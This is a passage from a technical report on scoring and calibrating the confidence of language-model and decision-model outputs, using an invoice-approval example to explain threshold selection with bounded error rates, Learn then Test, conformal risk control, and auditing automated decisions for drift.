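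Ranking transferred well to other models. The area averaged 0.81 on 13 models outside the training data. It was lowest for Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.78, and was 0.80 for GPT-6 Astra, which came out after the training. Transfer depended on the variety of models used in training. When Hayes and colleagues trained only on answers from the four strongest models, the area averaged 0.65 on 11 unseen models. Adding answers from three less capable models raised the average to 0.81.

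The probabilities transferred less well. On answers from four unseen open models, they were off by about 26 percentage points on average (an ECE of 0.26). Rescaling with 100 labelled answers cut the ECE to between 0.06 and 0.08, depending on the method. Hayes and colleagues recommend testing Pinocchio on a labelled sample of the operator's own cases. They suggest rescaling if only the probabilities are wrong, and retraining if the ranking is poor too.

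With the error rate among automated answers held at 5%, Pinocchio could automate only 14% to 21% of the answers from three of the training models. Coverage could be much higher on invoices, where 92% of decisions are right, because only about half of the test answers were right. However, Pinocchio accepts at most 1,500 characters of the question and 800 of the answer, which is too short for many invoices with their purchase orders.

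### Training a predictor on few labels

The number of wrong decisions limits what a predictor can learn. Alves and Vermeersch's training data contained about 22,000 wrong answers, whereas 500 randomly chosen invoices would contain only about 40. With so few, a classifier that reads thousands of numbers per invoice will find patterns that hold only by chance. When Pedapati and colleagues gave their classifier up to 256 extra numbers representing the question's text, it barely improved and sometimes got worse, even with 1,000 labels.

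The company could start with a few features, such as whether the supplier is new, the length of the invoice, the stated confidence and the share of votes. It could also label extra cases from groups with many errors, such as refusals, as long as it corrects for the oversampling when it calibrates the score. Sorting invoices by decision and supplier already reduces the weekly cost to $70,000, so the predictor has to bring it below that on labels not used for training.

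### An open model as a stand-in

If the company can't see the closed model's log-probabilities, it can send the same invoice to an open model that it runs itself. The score is the probability that the open model gives to the closed model's decision. Suppose the open model gives "pay" a probability of 0.97 and "refuse" a probability of 0.03. If the closed model chose "pay", the score is 0.97. If it chose "refuse", the score is 0.03 and the invoice goes to a reviewer. The open model should answer without reasoning first, because after a written argument its log-probabilities would have the same problem as any other model's.

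The score takes many distinct values, and the company needs no labels until it calibrates the score. But the score measures how likely a different model would be to make the same decision, not how uncertain the closed model was. An open model will often be less accurate than the closed one, so some invoices will look doubtful only because the open model handles them poorly.

Suppose the open model chooses wrongly on 20% of invoices and the closed model on 8%, and the company reviews every invoice on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1.6% of invoices. The company then reviews 2,480 invoices a week and acts on the other 7,520 without review, of which 160 are wrong. The errors cost $32,000 a week and the reviews cost $24,800, for a total of $56,800. The closed model was right on about three-quarters of the invoices reviewed.

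Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.31, which lies between the 0.26 and 0.36 that Gorbett and colleagues found for classifiers from different and related model families. Both models are then wrong on 5% of invoices. The company reviews only 1,800 invoices and acts on the other 8,200, of which 500 are wrong. The weekly cost rises to $118,000, which is more than reviewing every invoice would cost. The company could raise the threshold and also review agreements where the open model is less confident, but this would help only if the open model is less confident when both models are wrong.

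Hayes and colleagues tested a related method that uses a stand-in model's sampled answers instead of its log-probabilities. Qwen3-VL-8B answered each question five times, and the agreement among its answers served as a score for the closed model's answer. The ROC area was 0.47, no better than chance. The difficulty of the questions, rather than the use of a stand-in, may have caused this result, because agreement was also close to chance when they sampled Llama 3.1 8B to score its own answers to hard questions. The test gives little reason to trust a stand-in on difficult reasoning, but it doesn't show how well log-probabilities would work on invoices.

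### A language model as judge

The company can also send the invoice and the decision to a second language model and ask it for the probability that the decision is right. At one cent per request, checking all 10,000 invoices would cost $100 a week, which is very little compared with the cost of errors and reviews. If the second model writes the probability as text, the number has the usual weaknesses of stated confidence, including taking only a few distinct values.

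In Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, the judge was the same two-billion-parameter model that had written the answers. It received the passage, the question and the answer. The prompt stated that the judge did not know the correct answer and required a short reason before the probability. The judge gave 60% of the wrong answers a probability of at least 0.5. This result shows the limits of a small model judging its own answers, not those of a strong judge. Hayes and colleagues also found little value in a prompted judge, whose ROC area was 0.53 on answers from stronger models.

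A stronger judge would probably do better, but then the company should consider letting that model make the decision instead. If the judge is right on 96% of invoices and the first model on 92%, using the judge's decision halves the errors before anyone reviews a case. The first model's decision can then serve as a second vote. A separate judge makes more sense when checking is easier than deciding, for example when the first model cites a contract clause and the judge only has to confirm that it exists and applies.

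The company should also test whether to show the judge the first model's explanation. The explanation can reveal a mistake, such as a misread date, but a fluent argument could lead the judge to the same wrong answer. If the judge is an open model, the company can read the probability of the token "right" instead of asking for a figure. The score can then take many more values. Pinocchio is in effect a judge of this kind, further trained on graded answers.

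### What decision models return

TypeSafe's Jev drew attention to decision models in September 2026. In October, OpenAI made its Decisions API, built with GPT-6 Luna, generally available (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). Google, Perplexity, Liquid and Cloudflare have similar models, and Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions* documents another that works inside a database.

The services share three types of question. Gosthipaty and Lysandre (2026), in *Decision Models in Hugging Face*, use the example of a customer who was charged twice and wants a refund that day:

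| Question type | Example | What the service returns |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Is the customer requesting a refund? | The probability of "yes" |
| Choice | Which team should handle the request? | One of the listed options; Jev adds a probability for each option and a confidence value |
| Rubric | How urgent is the request? | A rating against ordered levels |

For a yes-or-no question, the operator still has to convert the probability of "yes" into confidence in the decision. A rubric rating is not a confidence score, because a rating of "very urgent" does not alone show whether the claim is more likely to be urgent or the rating is more likely to be wrong.

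Decision models are cheap. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, lists prices of 10 cents per million input tokens for OpenAI's model and 4.2 cents for Jev, with no charge for output. If an invoice and its instructions take 2,000 tokens, a weekly batch of 10,000 invoices would cost $2 with OpenAI and 84 cents with Jev.

### Making the decision or checking it

The company can use a decision model in place of its language model or as a check on it, and the two uses give different probabilities.

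In the first use, the decision model answers the question "should this invoice be paid?" and the company acts on its answer. The probability so obtained comes from the same computation as the decision, though it may be badly calibrated.

The drawback of a decision model is lower accuracy. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, cites an evaluation by Ibrahim and Zaki in which a commercial decision model did worse than the best language model on 14 of 15 text-labelling tasks. The median gap was 11.6 points on a 100-point F1 scale, at a median cost 44 times lower. A less accurate model with a good confidence score can still be the better choice. Suppose a decision model is right on only 88% of invoices, but its score can be used to select 5,800 with an error rate of 1.5%. The 87 errors cost $17,400 and reviewing the other 4,200 invoices costs $42,000. The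 total is $59,400 a week, compared with $70,000 for the more accurate language model with group accuracy as its only score.

In the second use, the language model makes a decision and the decision model estimates the probability that it is correct. The decision model has different knowledge from the language model, and if both make the same error, the estimate will be too high.

A score that is calibrated for the first use may also be wrong for the second. Suppose the decision model gives 1,000 invoices a 0.90 probability of being payable, and 900 of them are. The language model approves 880 of these invoices, including 860 that are payable, and refuses 120, including 40 that are payable. Its approvals are right 98% of the time and its refusals 67%, whereas the decision model's score implies 90% and 10%. The figures differ because the language model's decision contains information that the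 score leaves out. The company therefore has to calibrate the check on labelled decisions from its language model, separately for approvals and refusals.

In the tests so far, decision models have been weak at checking other models' answers. Laya checked Gemma's answers and could automate almost none of them at the 95% target. Hayes and colleagues used Jev to check 1,718 text answers from other models. Its ROC area was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for Pinocchio on the same answers, and its scores changed when they repeated identical requests. Jev did best on short factual answers and worst on problems with several steps of reasoning. In Islam's test, Jev made the decisions itself, and 58% to 60% of messages could have skipped review at a 95% accuracy target. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results support using decision models to make decisions more than they support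 using them to check other models' answers.

### Calibration claims and independent tests

Vendors promote decision models partly on the quality of their probabilities. TypeSafe claims that all of Jev's answers come with calibrated probabilities. As Islam points out, the launch post uses larger models' predictions as the reference and reports no calibration measures. Jev could agree with those models by repeating their mistakes. Customer reports are also weak evidence. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes a manager at the software company Box, who reports the same accuracy as OpenAI's ordinary service on 30 insurance certificates, at about five times the speed. Even 30 correct decisions out of 30 would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 9.5%.

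Islam, a data engineer, had Jev sort 1,232 messages from bank customers into 77 categories. It was right on 79.5%, but its average confidence was 88.1%. It gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 to 41% of its answers, and 97.5% of those were right. Of the answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, only 44% were right. Rescaling the confidences with 50 labelled messages lowered the typical expected calibration error from 0.092 to 0.059, and using 400 made almost no further difference.

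Rescaling can't solve two remaining problems. Any confidence threshold accepts or rejects all the answers scored 1.0 together, and 2.5% of them were wrong, so an operator who needed an automated error rate of 1% could not reach it with this score. For 6.2% of messages, Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly zero. A system that falls back on Jev's second choice when the first looks doubtful would still misclassify these messages.

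Other tests that Islam cites found different errors. Rafe and Das tested Jev on police reports of road crashes in Texas and found it underconfident, with a calibration slope of 1.63. This means that its log-odds have to be multiplied by 1.63 to match the outcomes, so a stated probability of 0.80 would correspond to about 0.91 if no other correction were needed. Another user asked Jev to predict 400 rolls of a fair die. It predicted a one every time, with an average probability of 83%, and was right 19% of the time. Rolls of a fair die are unpredictable, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary decisions, but it shows that Jev can report high confidence when the input gives no reason for it.

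Jev was therefore overconfident on bank messages and underconfident on crash reports. No single correction, such as subtracting ten points from every score, would work for both.

### Why a default threshold of 0.5 fails

Many decision models are set up to answer "yes" when the probability is at least 0.5. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Saha (2026) uses an invented example to show why this can go wrong. If a model gives every failure a score of 0.40 and every success a score of 0.10, a threshold of 0.30 separates them perfectly, but a threshold of 0.50 finds no failures.

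Saha's experiment compared six decision models on 100 records of conversations and actions by an AI agent that handled apartment rentals. The models had to find records with an error, such as a failed booking, and people had labelled each record. Saha looked for thresholds at which at least 80% of the flagged records contained an error and the model found at least 80% of the errors. Such thresholds existed for Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1-ultra and OpenAI's model, but not for Jev, Liquid's smaller d1 or Cloudflare's Clef Flash. OpenAI's model was best at separating records with errors from those without. Choosing a threshold from the labels instead of using 0.5 helped d1 and Clef Flash more than the three leading models. With only 100 records, a few different labels could change which models qualify, so the ranking is less certain than the need to choose a threshold for each model.

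Levin (2026), in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, gives a smaller example with 20 support tickets, ten of them about billing. Google's Gemini Decision 1 gave eight of the ten a probability above 0.77. The other two, about extra users on a plan and financial statements for an audit, scored about 0.41, so the default threshold would have sent them to the wrong team. The instructions defined billing as "charges, invoices, payments or refunds", which doesn't clearly cover either ticket. A better definition might have raised both scores, and a threshold chosen for one wording may not suit another. Levin considers 20 tickets too few for choosing a threshold and recommends labelling at least 100 to 150 cases of each answer.

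When one kind of error costs more than the other, the right cut-off differs from 0.5, even if the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. If a wrong payment costs the invoice company $350, a wrong refusal costs $50, and nobody reviews the invoices, paying has the lower expected cost only when the probability that the invoice is payable exceeds 350 / 400 = 0.875.

A review queue makes the default cutoff of 0.5 less dangerous. A billing ticket with a probability of 0.41 is labeled "not billing" with a confidence of only 0.59, so any strict review threshold would send it to a person. The failures in Saha's invented example would also go to a person, since their confidence would be 0.60. The default does the most harm when a system acts on every answer, however close the probability is to 0.5.

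## Choosing a threshold with a bounded error rate and keeping it valid

Suppose the invoice company has built a substitute score by one of these methods and has labelled 1,000 randomly chosen decisions. It has promised its auditor that at most 5% of the decisions it acts on without review will be wrong. It needs a threshold that meets this limit on unlabelled invoices, and it needs to find out if the threshold later stops doing so.

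### Calibration maps

A calibration map uses labelled decisions to turn a raw score into a probability. Temperature scaling divides the score's log-odds by one fitted number. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·x + b))

Here x is the raw score or its log-odds. If x is the log-odds, setting a = 0.5 and b = 0.3 changes a raw score of 0.99 to 0.93 and one of 0.90 to 0.80.

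Binning groups cases with similar scores and replaces each score with its group's measured accuracy. Isotonic regression forms the groups from the data by merging neighbouring scores whenever the higher score has the lower accuracy. If decisions scored 0.90 are right 94% of the time and an equal number scored 0.95 are right 92% of the time, both get a score of 0.93.

| Map | Numbers to fit | Labels needed, roughly |
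|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One | 50 to 100 |
| Platt scaling | Two | 100 to 200 |
| Binning | One per group | 100 per group |
| Isotonic regression | One per step, with the data deciding how many steps | 1,000 or more |

These are rules of thumb. For a group that is right 90% of the time, 100 labels give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of three percentage points. The number of wrong decisions among the labels also matters. Hayes and colleagues rescaled Pinocchio's scores with 100 labels, but about half of their test answers were wrong, so those labels probably included about 50 errors. The invoice company would need more than 600 random labels to find that many.

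An order-preserving map can't improve the ranking or add distinct values. Each threshold on the new score accepts the same cases as some threshold on the old one. Binning and isotonic regression usually merge values, which can shift the measured ROC area slightly but adds no information. To change the order, the company has to add information, for example by fitting separate maps for approvals and refusals.

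Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested temperature scaling on two decision models, Jev and the open-weight Laya, which had to identify what users wanted from short requests. For one version of Laya, scaling cut the ECE on English requests from 0.232 to 0.022. Scaling could not correct Jev, which rounds its probabilities to two decimals. About three-quarters of Jev's answers gave one option a probability of exactly 1.00 and the others zero. The log-odds of these probabilities are infinite, and dividing them by a temperature leaves them infinite.

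The company needs a map for the cost rule or to show probabilities to reviewers, but not for an accuracy target.

### Fitting, choosing and testing

As with groups, the company needs separate labels for choosing a threshold and for measuring its error rate. Alves and Vermeersch set a threshold for 97% accuracy on one of their text-only predictors, but accuracy on held-out answers was 94.2%, so the error rate was nearly twice their target.

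The company can divide its 1,000 labels into 200 for fitting, 500 for choosing and 300 for testing. Lonkar recommends keeping related documents together, so all invoices from one supplier should go into the same part. The procedure is then:

1. Fit the score and any calibration map on the 200 fitting labels, and make no further changes to them.
2. Write down the candidate thresholds before looking at the choosing labels.
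3. For each candidate, count the decisions that pass and how many of them are wrong.
4. Calculate the exact binomial bound on the error rate from these counts.
5. Correct for having checked several candidates.
6. Use the lowest threshold that still qualifies. If none does, send everything to review.
7. Measure the error rate of that threshold once, on the 300 test labels.

Suppose the 500 choosing labels give these counts:

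| Threshold | Decisions that pass | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 0.98 | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 360 | 10 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 0.85 | 400 | 16 | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 0.80 | 430 | 21 | 4.9% | 7.0% |

If the company went by the observed error rate alone, it would choose a threshold of 0.80 and automate 86% of invoices. But the true error rate at that threshold could easily be above 5%. Brom and Weigang explain that this rule picks the first threshold where the estimate meets the target, so the true rate is about as likely to exceed the target as to meet it.

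The bounds rule out 0.80 and 0.85. But the company has checked six candidates, so it has to split the 5% allowance among them, as it would for groups. This split, called the Bonferroni correction, leaves 0.83% for each. If the true error rate at 0.90 were 5%, a sample of 360 would contain ten or fewer errors 2.7% of the time. This is more than 0.83%, so 0.90 fails and the company has to use 0.95, which automates 60% of invoices.

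Fixed-sequence testing avoids this penalty. The company starts at the strictest threshold, works down, and stops at the first failure. Here 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 pass and 0.85 fails, so the company can use 0.90 and automate 72%. Each check can use the full 5% because the company can end up with a bad threshold only if the strictest bad one passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This holds only if the company fixes the order in advance and stops at the first failure.

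The lower threshold meets the target but costs more. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 adds 60 decisions, of which seven (12%) are errors, and at these rates the weekly cost would rise from $52,000 to $68,000. The company should therefore use 0.95, which also meets the target by a wider margin.

The test labels check for mistakes in the procedure, such as the same invoice appearing in two parts of the data. At a threshold of 0.95, about 180 of the 300 test invoices would pass, with about two errors. If the company found 15 or more errors, it should conclude that the threshold does not keep the error rate within the promised bound. It would then need fresh labels to choose another threshold, because the test set would have influenced its decision.

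If the company has too few labels to split into three parts, it could use cross-validation, which repeatedly chooses a threshold on some of the labels and tests it on the rest. Saha recommends running five rounds and reporting any in which no threshold qualified. Cross-validation makes better use of the labels but does not give the same guarantee.

### Tied scores and cases where nothing qualifies

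The stated-confidence score from the earlier example had only six values, and 58% of invoices shared the value 0.95. In a sample of 500, 120 decisions might have the top value of 0.98, with one error. The bound is 3.9%, so this threshold qualifies. The next threshold adds all 290 decisions scored 0.95. If 17 of these are wrong, the total is 18 errors in 410. The observed rate is 4.4%, but the bound is 6.4%, so this threshold fails. The company can therefore automate only 24% of invoices.

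The lower threshold, which would automate 82% of decisions, had a true error rate of 4.5%, so it would have met the promised 5% limit. But to have even a 50% chance of proving this with a bound below 5%, the company would need about 5,500 labelled decisions above the threshold. It would do better to split the tied group by supplier, as long as it decides on the split before looking at the labels used to choose the threshold.

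If the company had promised an error rate of 2%, neither score would have a qualifying threshold. The six-value score fails immediately, because even 120 decisions without an error would give a bound of 2.5%. With the finer score, the 100 decisions at 0.99 are too few for that threshold to qualify even with no errors, so the company may skip it. But the bound at 0.98 is 2.3%, so the search stops there. All 10,000 invoices then have to go to review, which costs $100,000 a week.

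The true error rate at 0.95 might well be the observed 1%. If so, about 1,000 labelled decisions above the threshold would give the company an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 2%. Since 60% of invoices score that high, it would need to label about 1,650 in total.

More labels don't help if the model lacks the information to decide. Brom and Weigang prove that no threshold can raise the accuracy of automated decisions above what the input allows. For example, if nothing in an invoice shows whether the goods arrived, the company needs delivery records.

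### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the search for a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis for each candidate threshold is that its error rate is above the limit. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few errors if the rate were exactly at the limit, such as the 2.7% calculated above. A candidate qualifies if its p-value is low enough after correcting for multiple tests, which can be done with Bonferroni or fixed-sequence testing.

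If the company sets an error limit of 5% and a confidence level of 95%, the guarantee is that at least 95% of the samples it could have drawn lead either to a threshold whose true automated error rate is no more than 5% or to no threshold. The guarantee requires the labelled decisions to be independent and to come from the same population as the new ones. The score doesn't have to be calibrated, and the error rate doesn't have to fall steadily as the threshold rises. The method can also choose separate thresholds for payments and refusals at the same time.

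Brom and Weigang measured how often such promises hold. They treated a set of labelled requests as the whole population, drew thousands of calibration samples from it, and checked whether the threshold chosen from each sample met the target on the full set. In 147 of 190 tests, thresholds chosen by observed accuracy missed the target in clearly more than 5% of samples. Learn then Test did so in none. (A sample that led to no automation counted as a success.)

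This protection can reduce coverage considerably. For Jev on Portuguese requests with a 99% accuracy target, choosing the threshold by observed accuracy automated 85% of requests but missed the target in 39% of samples. Learn then Test automated 34% of requests and missed the target in 1.4% of samples. At a 95% target, which Jev met more easily, the two methods automated 99% and 97% of requests, respectively.

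Brom and Weigang also tried a Bayesian rule that keeps searching after a failure and takes the lowest threshold that passes. On average, it automated more than Learn then Test in 128 of the 190 tests and never less, but it lacks Learn then Test's guarantee. On new items from outside the original data, all the rules based on bounds, including Learn then Test, failed to control the error rate as promised in two of six cases.

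### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) offers a simpler method that limits an average loss. The loss must be monotone, so a stricter threshold can never increase it for any case. The automated error rate is not monotone, because a stricter threshold can remove a larger share of the right decisions than of the wrong ones, which raises the rate.

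The company can instead count a loss of 1 whenever it acts on a wrong decision without review, and 0 for every other invoice. The method then takes the lowest threshold at which

(k + 1) / (N + 1) ≤ limit.

Here k is the number of wrong decisions that pass and N is the number of labelled decisions, including those that don't pass. With a limit of 2% and the 500 labels used to choose the threshold, a threshold of 0.95 gives 4/501 = 0.8% and qualifies, while 0.90 gives 11/501 = 2.2% and does not.

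This limit applies to all invoices, not only the automated ones. A 2% overall loss would mean an automated error rate of 3.3% if 60% of invoices are automated, or 8.3% if only 24% are.

The guarantee is also weaker because it averages over all the samples the company could have drawn. Some samples will give a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit, and the method doesn't control how often this happens. An auditor who wants 95% confidence in the threshold in use should therefore ask for Learn then Test. The averaged guarantee requires the labelled and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

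If the loss is not monotone, the guarantee can fail completely, as *Conformal Risk Control* proves with a constructed example. One remedy is to replace the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that stability is also enough for a guarantee, where stability broadly means that no single case has much influence on the chosen threshold.

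Conformal abstention applies risk control to language models that may decline to answer. Before relying on its guaranteed error rate, an operator should check whether the guarantee covers all questions or only the answered ones.

### Methods for models without log-probabilities

*API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) adapts conformal prediction to models that return only text. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Estimating the model's probability for an answer to within one percentage point would take about 9,600 requests. The method only needs to rank answers, so Su and colleagues sampled far fewer, for example 30 per question.

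Many answers then had the same frequency, so to separate them the score also uses how varied all the answers to the question were and how similar each answer was to the most common one. On trivia questions, when the sets had to contain the right answer 75% of the time, those for Llama 2 13B averaged 1.43 answers, compared with 1.55 for the best method that used log-probabilities. On another dataset, the method did worse than the log-probability methods at the strictest setting and better at the others.

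For a choice between "pay" and "refuse", these additions, like semantic entropy, do not break ties. The guarantee also applies to all sets, while the company needs a limit on errors among the decisions it automates. Suppose it acts automatically when the set contains one answer and reviews the invoice when the set contains both. A 95% guarantee allows 500 of 10,000 sets to omit the right answer, and a set with both answers can't omit it. If only 4,000 sets contain a single answer, all 500 errors could be among them, so up to 12.5% of the automated decisions could be wrong.

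*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) directly limited the error rate among accepted decisions. Language models judged which of two texts people would prefer, and fixed-sequence testing set the confidence threshold for each model. Each case went to a cheap model first and moved to a stronger one if the confidence was below the threshold. If no model reached its threshold, the case got no verdict.

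Jung and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries, with 500 calibration cases, a target of 90% agreement with people and a required confidence of 90%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the system met the target 90.8% of the time and judged 55.7% of pairs. A threshold chosen for GPT-4 Turbo by observed agreement covered 57.7% of pairs but met the target only 47.5% of the time. Treating the model's probabilities as accurate and setting the threshold at 0.90 met it 42% of the time.

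The confidence score in that experiment was the average of the model's label probabilities over several prompts, each with examples from a different human annotator, so it can't be computed as described on a service that hides log-probabilities. The threshold procedure works with any score, so votes could replace the probabilities, but five votes on a two-way choice give only three possible majority shares.

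Later work has confirmed that thresholds chosen by observed accuracy often exceed their error limit. Besides their own results, Brom and Weigang cite a 2026 study of yes-or-no decision models, where this happened in about half the settings, and a study of signal detectors, where it happened in 49% to 73% of trials.

### What an average can hide

A bound on the automated error rate covers all automated cases together, so one group of cases can have a much higher error rate. Suppose the company automates 6,000 invoices and 60 are wrong, an error rate of 1%. If 200 of the invoices are in foreign currencies and 30 of those are wrong, the error rate for that group is 15%. Brom and Weigang found a similar gap in calibration for one version of Laya, which had an ECE of 0.045 over all Portuguese requests and 0.312 on requests about dates and times.

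The company can set an error limit for each important group as well as for the total. If it automates only when every group passes, it can test each group at the full 5%, because a group over its limit would have to pass its own test for automation to go ahead. If it automates whichever groups pass, it has to divide the 5% among all the groups it tests. In both cases, it needs enough labels in each group.

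Even a limit on a group's error rate is an average, so it doesn't show that any particular invoice is safe to pay. It also applies only to the population that the labeled examples came from.

### Auditing automated decisions

Once the system is running, most new labels come from reviewed invoices, so the company rarely sees errors among the automated ones. This is the selective labels problem. If the company recalibrated its score using only reviewed invoices, it would have no evidence about scores above the threshold. If it counted automated decisions as correct whenever nobody complained, checking fewer of them would make the system look more accurate.

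The remedy is to audit a random sample of automated decisions. Software should draw the sample, and the labellers should not know that the company has already acted. Alves and Vermeersch also recommend having people review some high-confidence answers, both to detect changes and to collect data for retraining.

As with separate samples of approvals and refusals, the results then need weights, and each case's weight is one divided by its sampling rate. Suppose the company uses the threshold of 0.95 and audits 2% of its 6,000 automated invoices, or 120 a week. Over five weeks, reviewers and auditors find:

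| | Invoices | Checked | Wrong among those checked | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 20,000 | 20,000 | 3,700 | 1 | 3,700 |
| Automated | 30,000 | 600 | 6 | 50 | 300 |

The model's estimated error rate is 4,000 / 50,000 = 8%. Without the weights, it would be 3,706 / 20,600 = 18%, because reviewed invoices make up nearly all the checked cases. The company can audit expensive invoices at a higher rate, as long as each gets a correspondingly lower weight. It should use the same weights when it refits a calibration map.

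### How long an audit takes to notice a change

If the automated error rate rises from 1% to 2%, the 120 audited invoices would contain an average of 2.4 errors a week instead of 1.2. Three errors in one week would be weak evidence of a rise, since at least three occur in about 12% of weeks even at the old rate.

Over seven weeks, the company audits 840 invoices and expects 8.4 errors at the old rate and 16.8 at the new one. If it raises an alarm at 14 or more errors, the chance of a false alarm is just under 5%, and the chance of detecting the rise is about 79%. A 2% audit therefore takes about seven weeks to detect this change fairly reliably. If the company checks only at the end of fixed seven-week periods and the rise begins partway through one, detection could take almost twice as long.

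In seven weeks, the higher error rate causes 420 additional errors, which cost $84,000. Auditing 10% of automated invoices would supply 840 labels in about a week and a half, but at $20 per label it would cost $12,000 a week, as much as the additional errors. A cheaper plan is to audit 2% normally and briefly increase the audit rate when something looks unusual.

Large changes show up much sooner. If the error rate jumps to 5%, an alarm that goes off at four errors in a week would detect the change in about 86% of weeks. At the normal rate of 1%, this alarm would go off by chance in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year.

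Labelling mistakes slow detection. If labellers are wrong on 2% of invoices, the measured rates are about 3.0% and 3.9%, and detecting the rise takes about 18 weeks. A second person should check at least every apparent error. This removes most of the false errors, but it won't find the errors that the first labeller missed.

### Silent updates and new kinds of case

Chauvin and colleagues found suspected silent model changes at a rate of about one per endpoint every 14 months. At one provider, Fireworks, the rate was 2.2 a year. They asked four providers about earlier changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

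Their single-token test costs about 14 cents a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices, but it needs log-probabilities. Without them, an operator has to compare answers. In their experiments on small changes to open models, a test with 100 algebra questions detected changes almost as well, with an ROC area of 0.88 compared with 0.92 for the single-token test. Running the algebra test hourly would cost $332 a year, and running it weekly would cost about $2.

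The invoice company could do something similar by sending the same 200 old invoices to the model every week and recording the decisions and scores. It should first repeat the test several times on the same day to see how much the decisions and scores normally vary. A shift larger than this normal variation suggests that something has changed, but it doesn't show whether the model has become better or worse on new invoices.

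A threshold can become invalid because the invoices change, even if the model stays the same. When Brom and Weigang calibrated Jev on English requests with a 95% accuracy target, the threshold met that target in only 8 of 51 other language versions. Ordinary typing mistakes were also enough to make a threshold calibrated on clean text miss its target. If the invoice company starts accepting phone photographs or buys a business in another country, its old labeled invoices may no longer be a valid basis for the threshold.

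A change in the share of approvals, an increase in new suppliers or a shift in the scores should prompt a new sample, although Lonkar notes that these signs cannot establish accuracy. In Brom and Weigang's experiments with gradually changing data, automatic retraining did not meet the standard they had set in advance. When the model was getting worse, checking every period whether the threshold still qualified kept the error rate within the promised limit more often.

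### When to recalibrate or stop automating

The company should decide what it will do about each warning before the system goes live. A possible plan is:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The company changes the model, prompt, reasoning setting, parser or score | Run the new version without acting on its decisions until a threshold qualifies on new labels |
| Results on the fixed set of invoices shift beyond their normal variation | Review everything until a new sample shows whether the threshold still qualifies |
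| Coverage or the mix of invoices moves outside its usual range | Raise the audit rate to 10% and label a fresh sample of the unusual cases |
| The seven-week audit alarm goes off | Label a new sample, then recalibrate and choose a new threshold |
| The one-week audit alarm goes off | Review everything and look for the cause |
| A new type of invoice appears | Review all invoices of this type until they have enough labels of their own |

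Lonkar recommends returning to the last approved version after a serious failure. This means restoring the prompt, software and threshold along with the model. A company can do this with a model it runs itself, but an outside provider may have withdrawn or altered the old version.

Raising the threshold slightly is not a safe substitute for full review, because if the model has started to misread a common invoice layout, the wrong decisions may have the highest scores. The stricter threshold has to pass the same test on new labels as any other threshold.

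Full review would also take two and a half times as many reviewers, because the company normally reviews only 4,000 of its 10,000 weekly invoices. If it can't find them, it should decide in advance which payments can wait. While everything is under review, the company can draw a random sample from all invoices and have it labelled blind. If the labellers can get through 500 in a week, the company can test a new threshold the week after.
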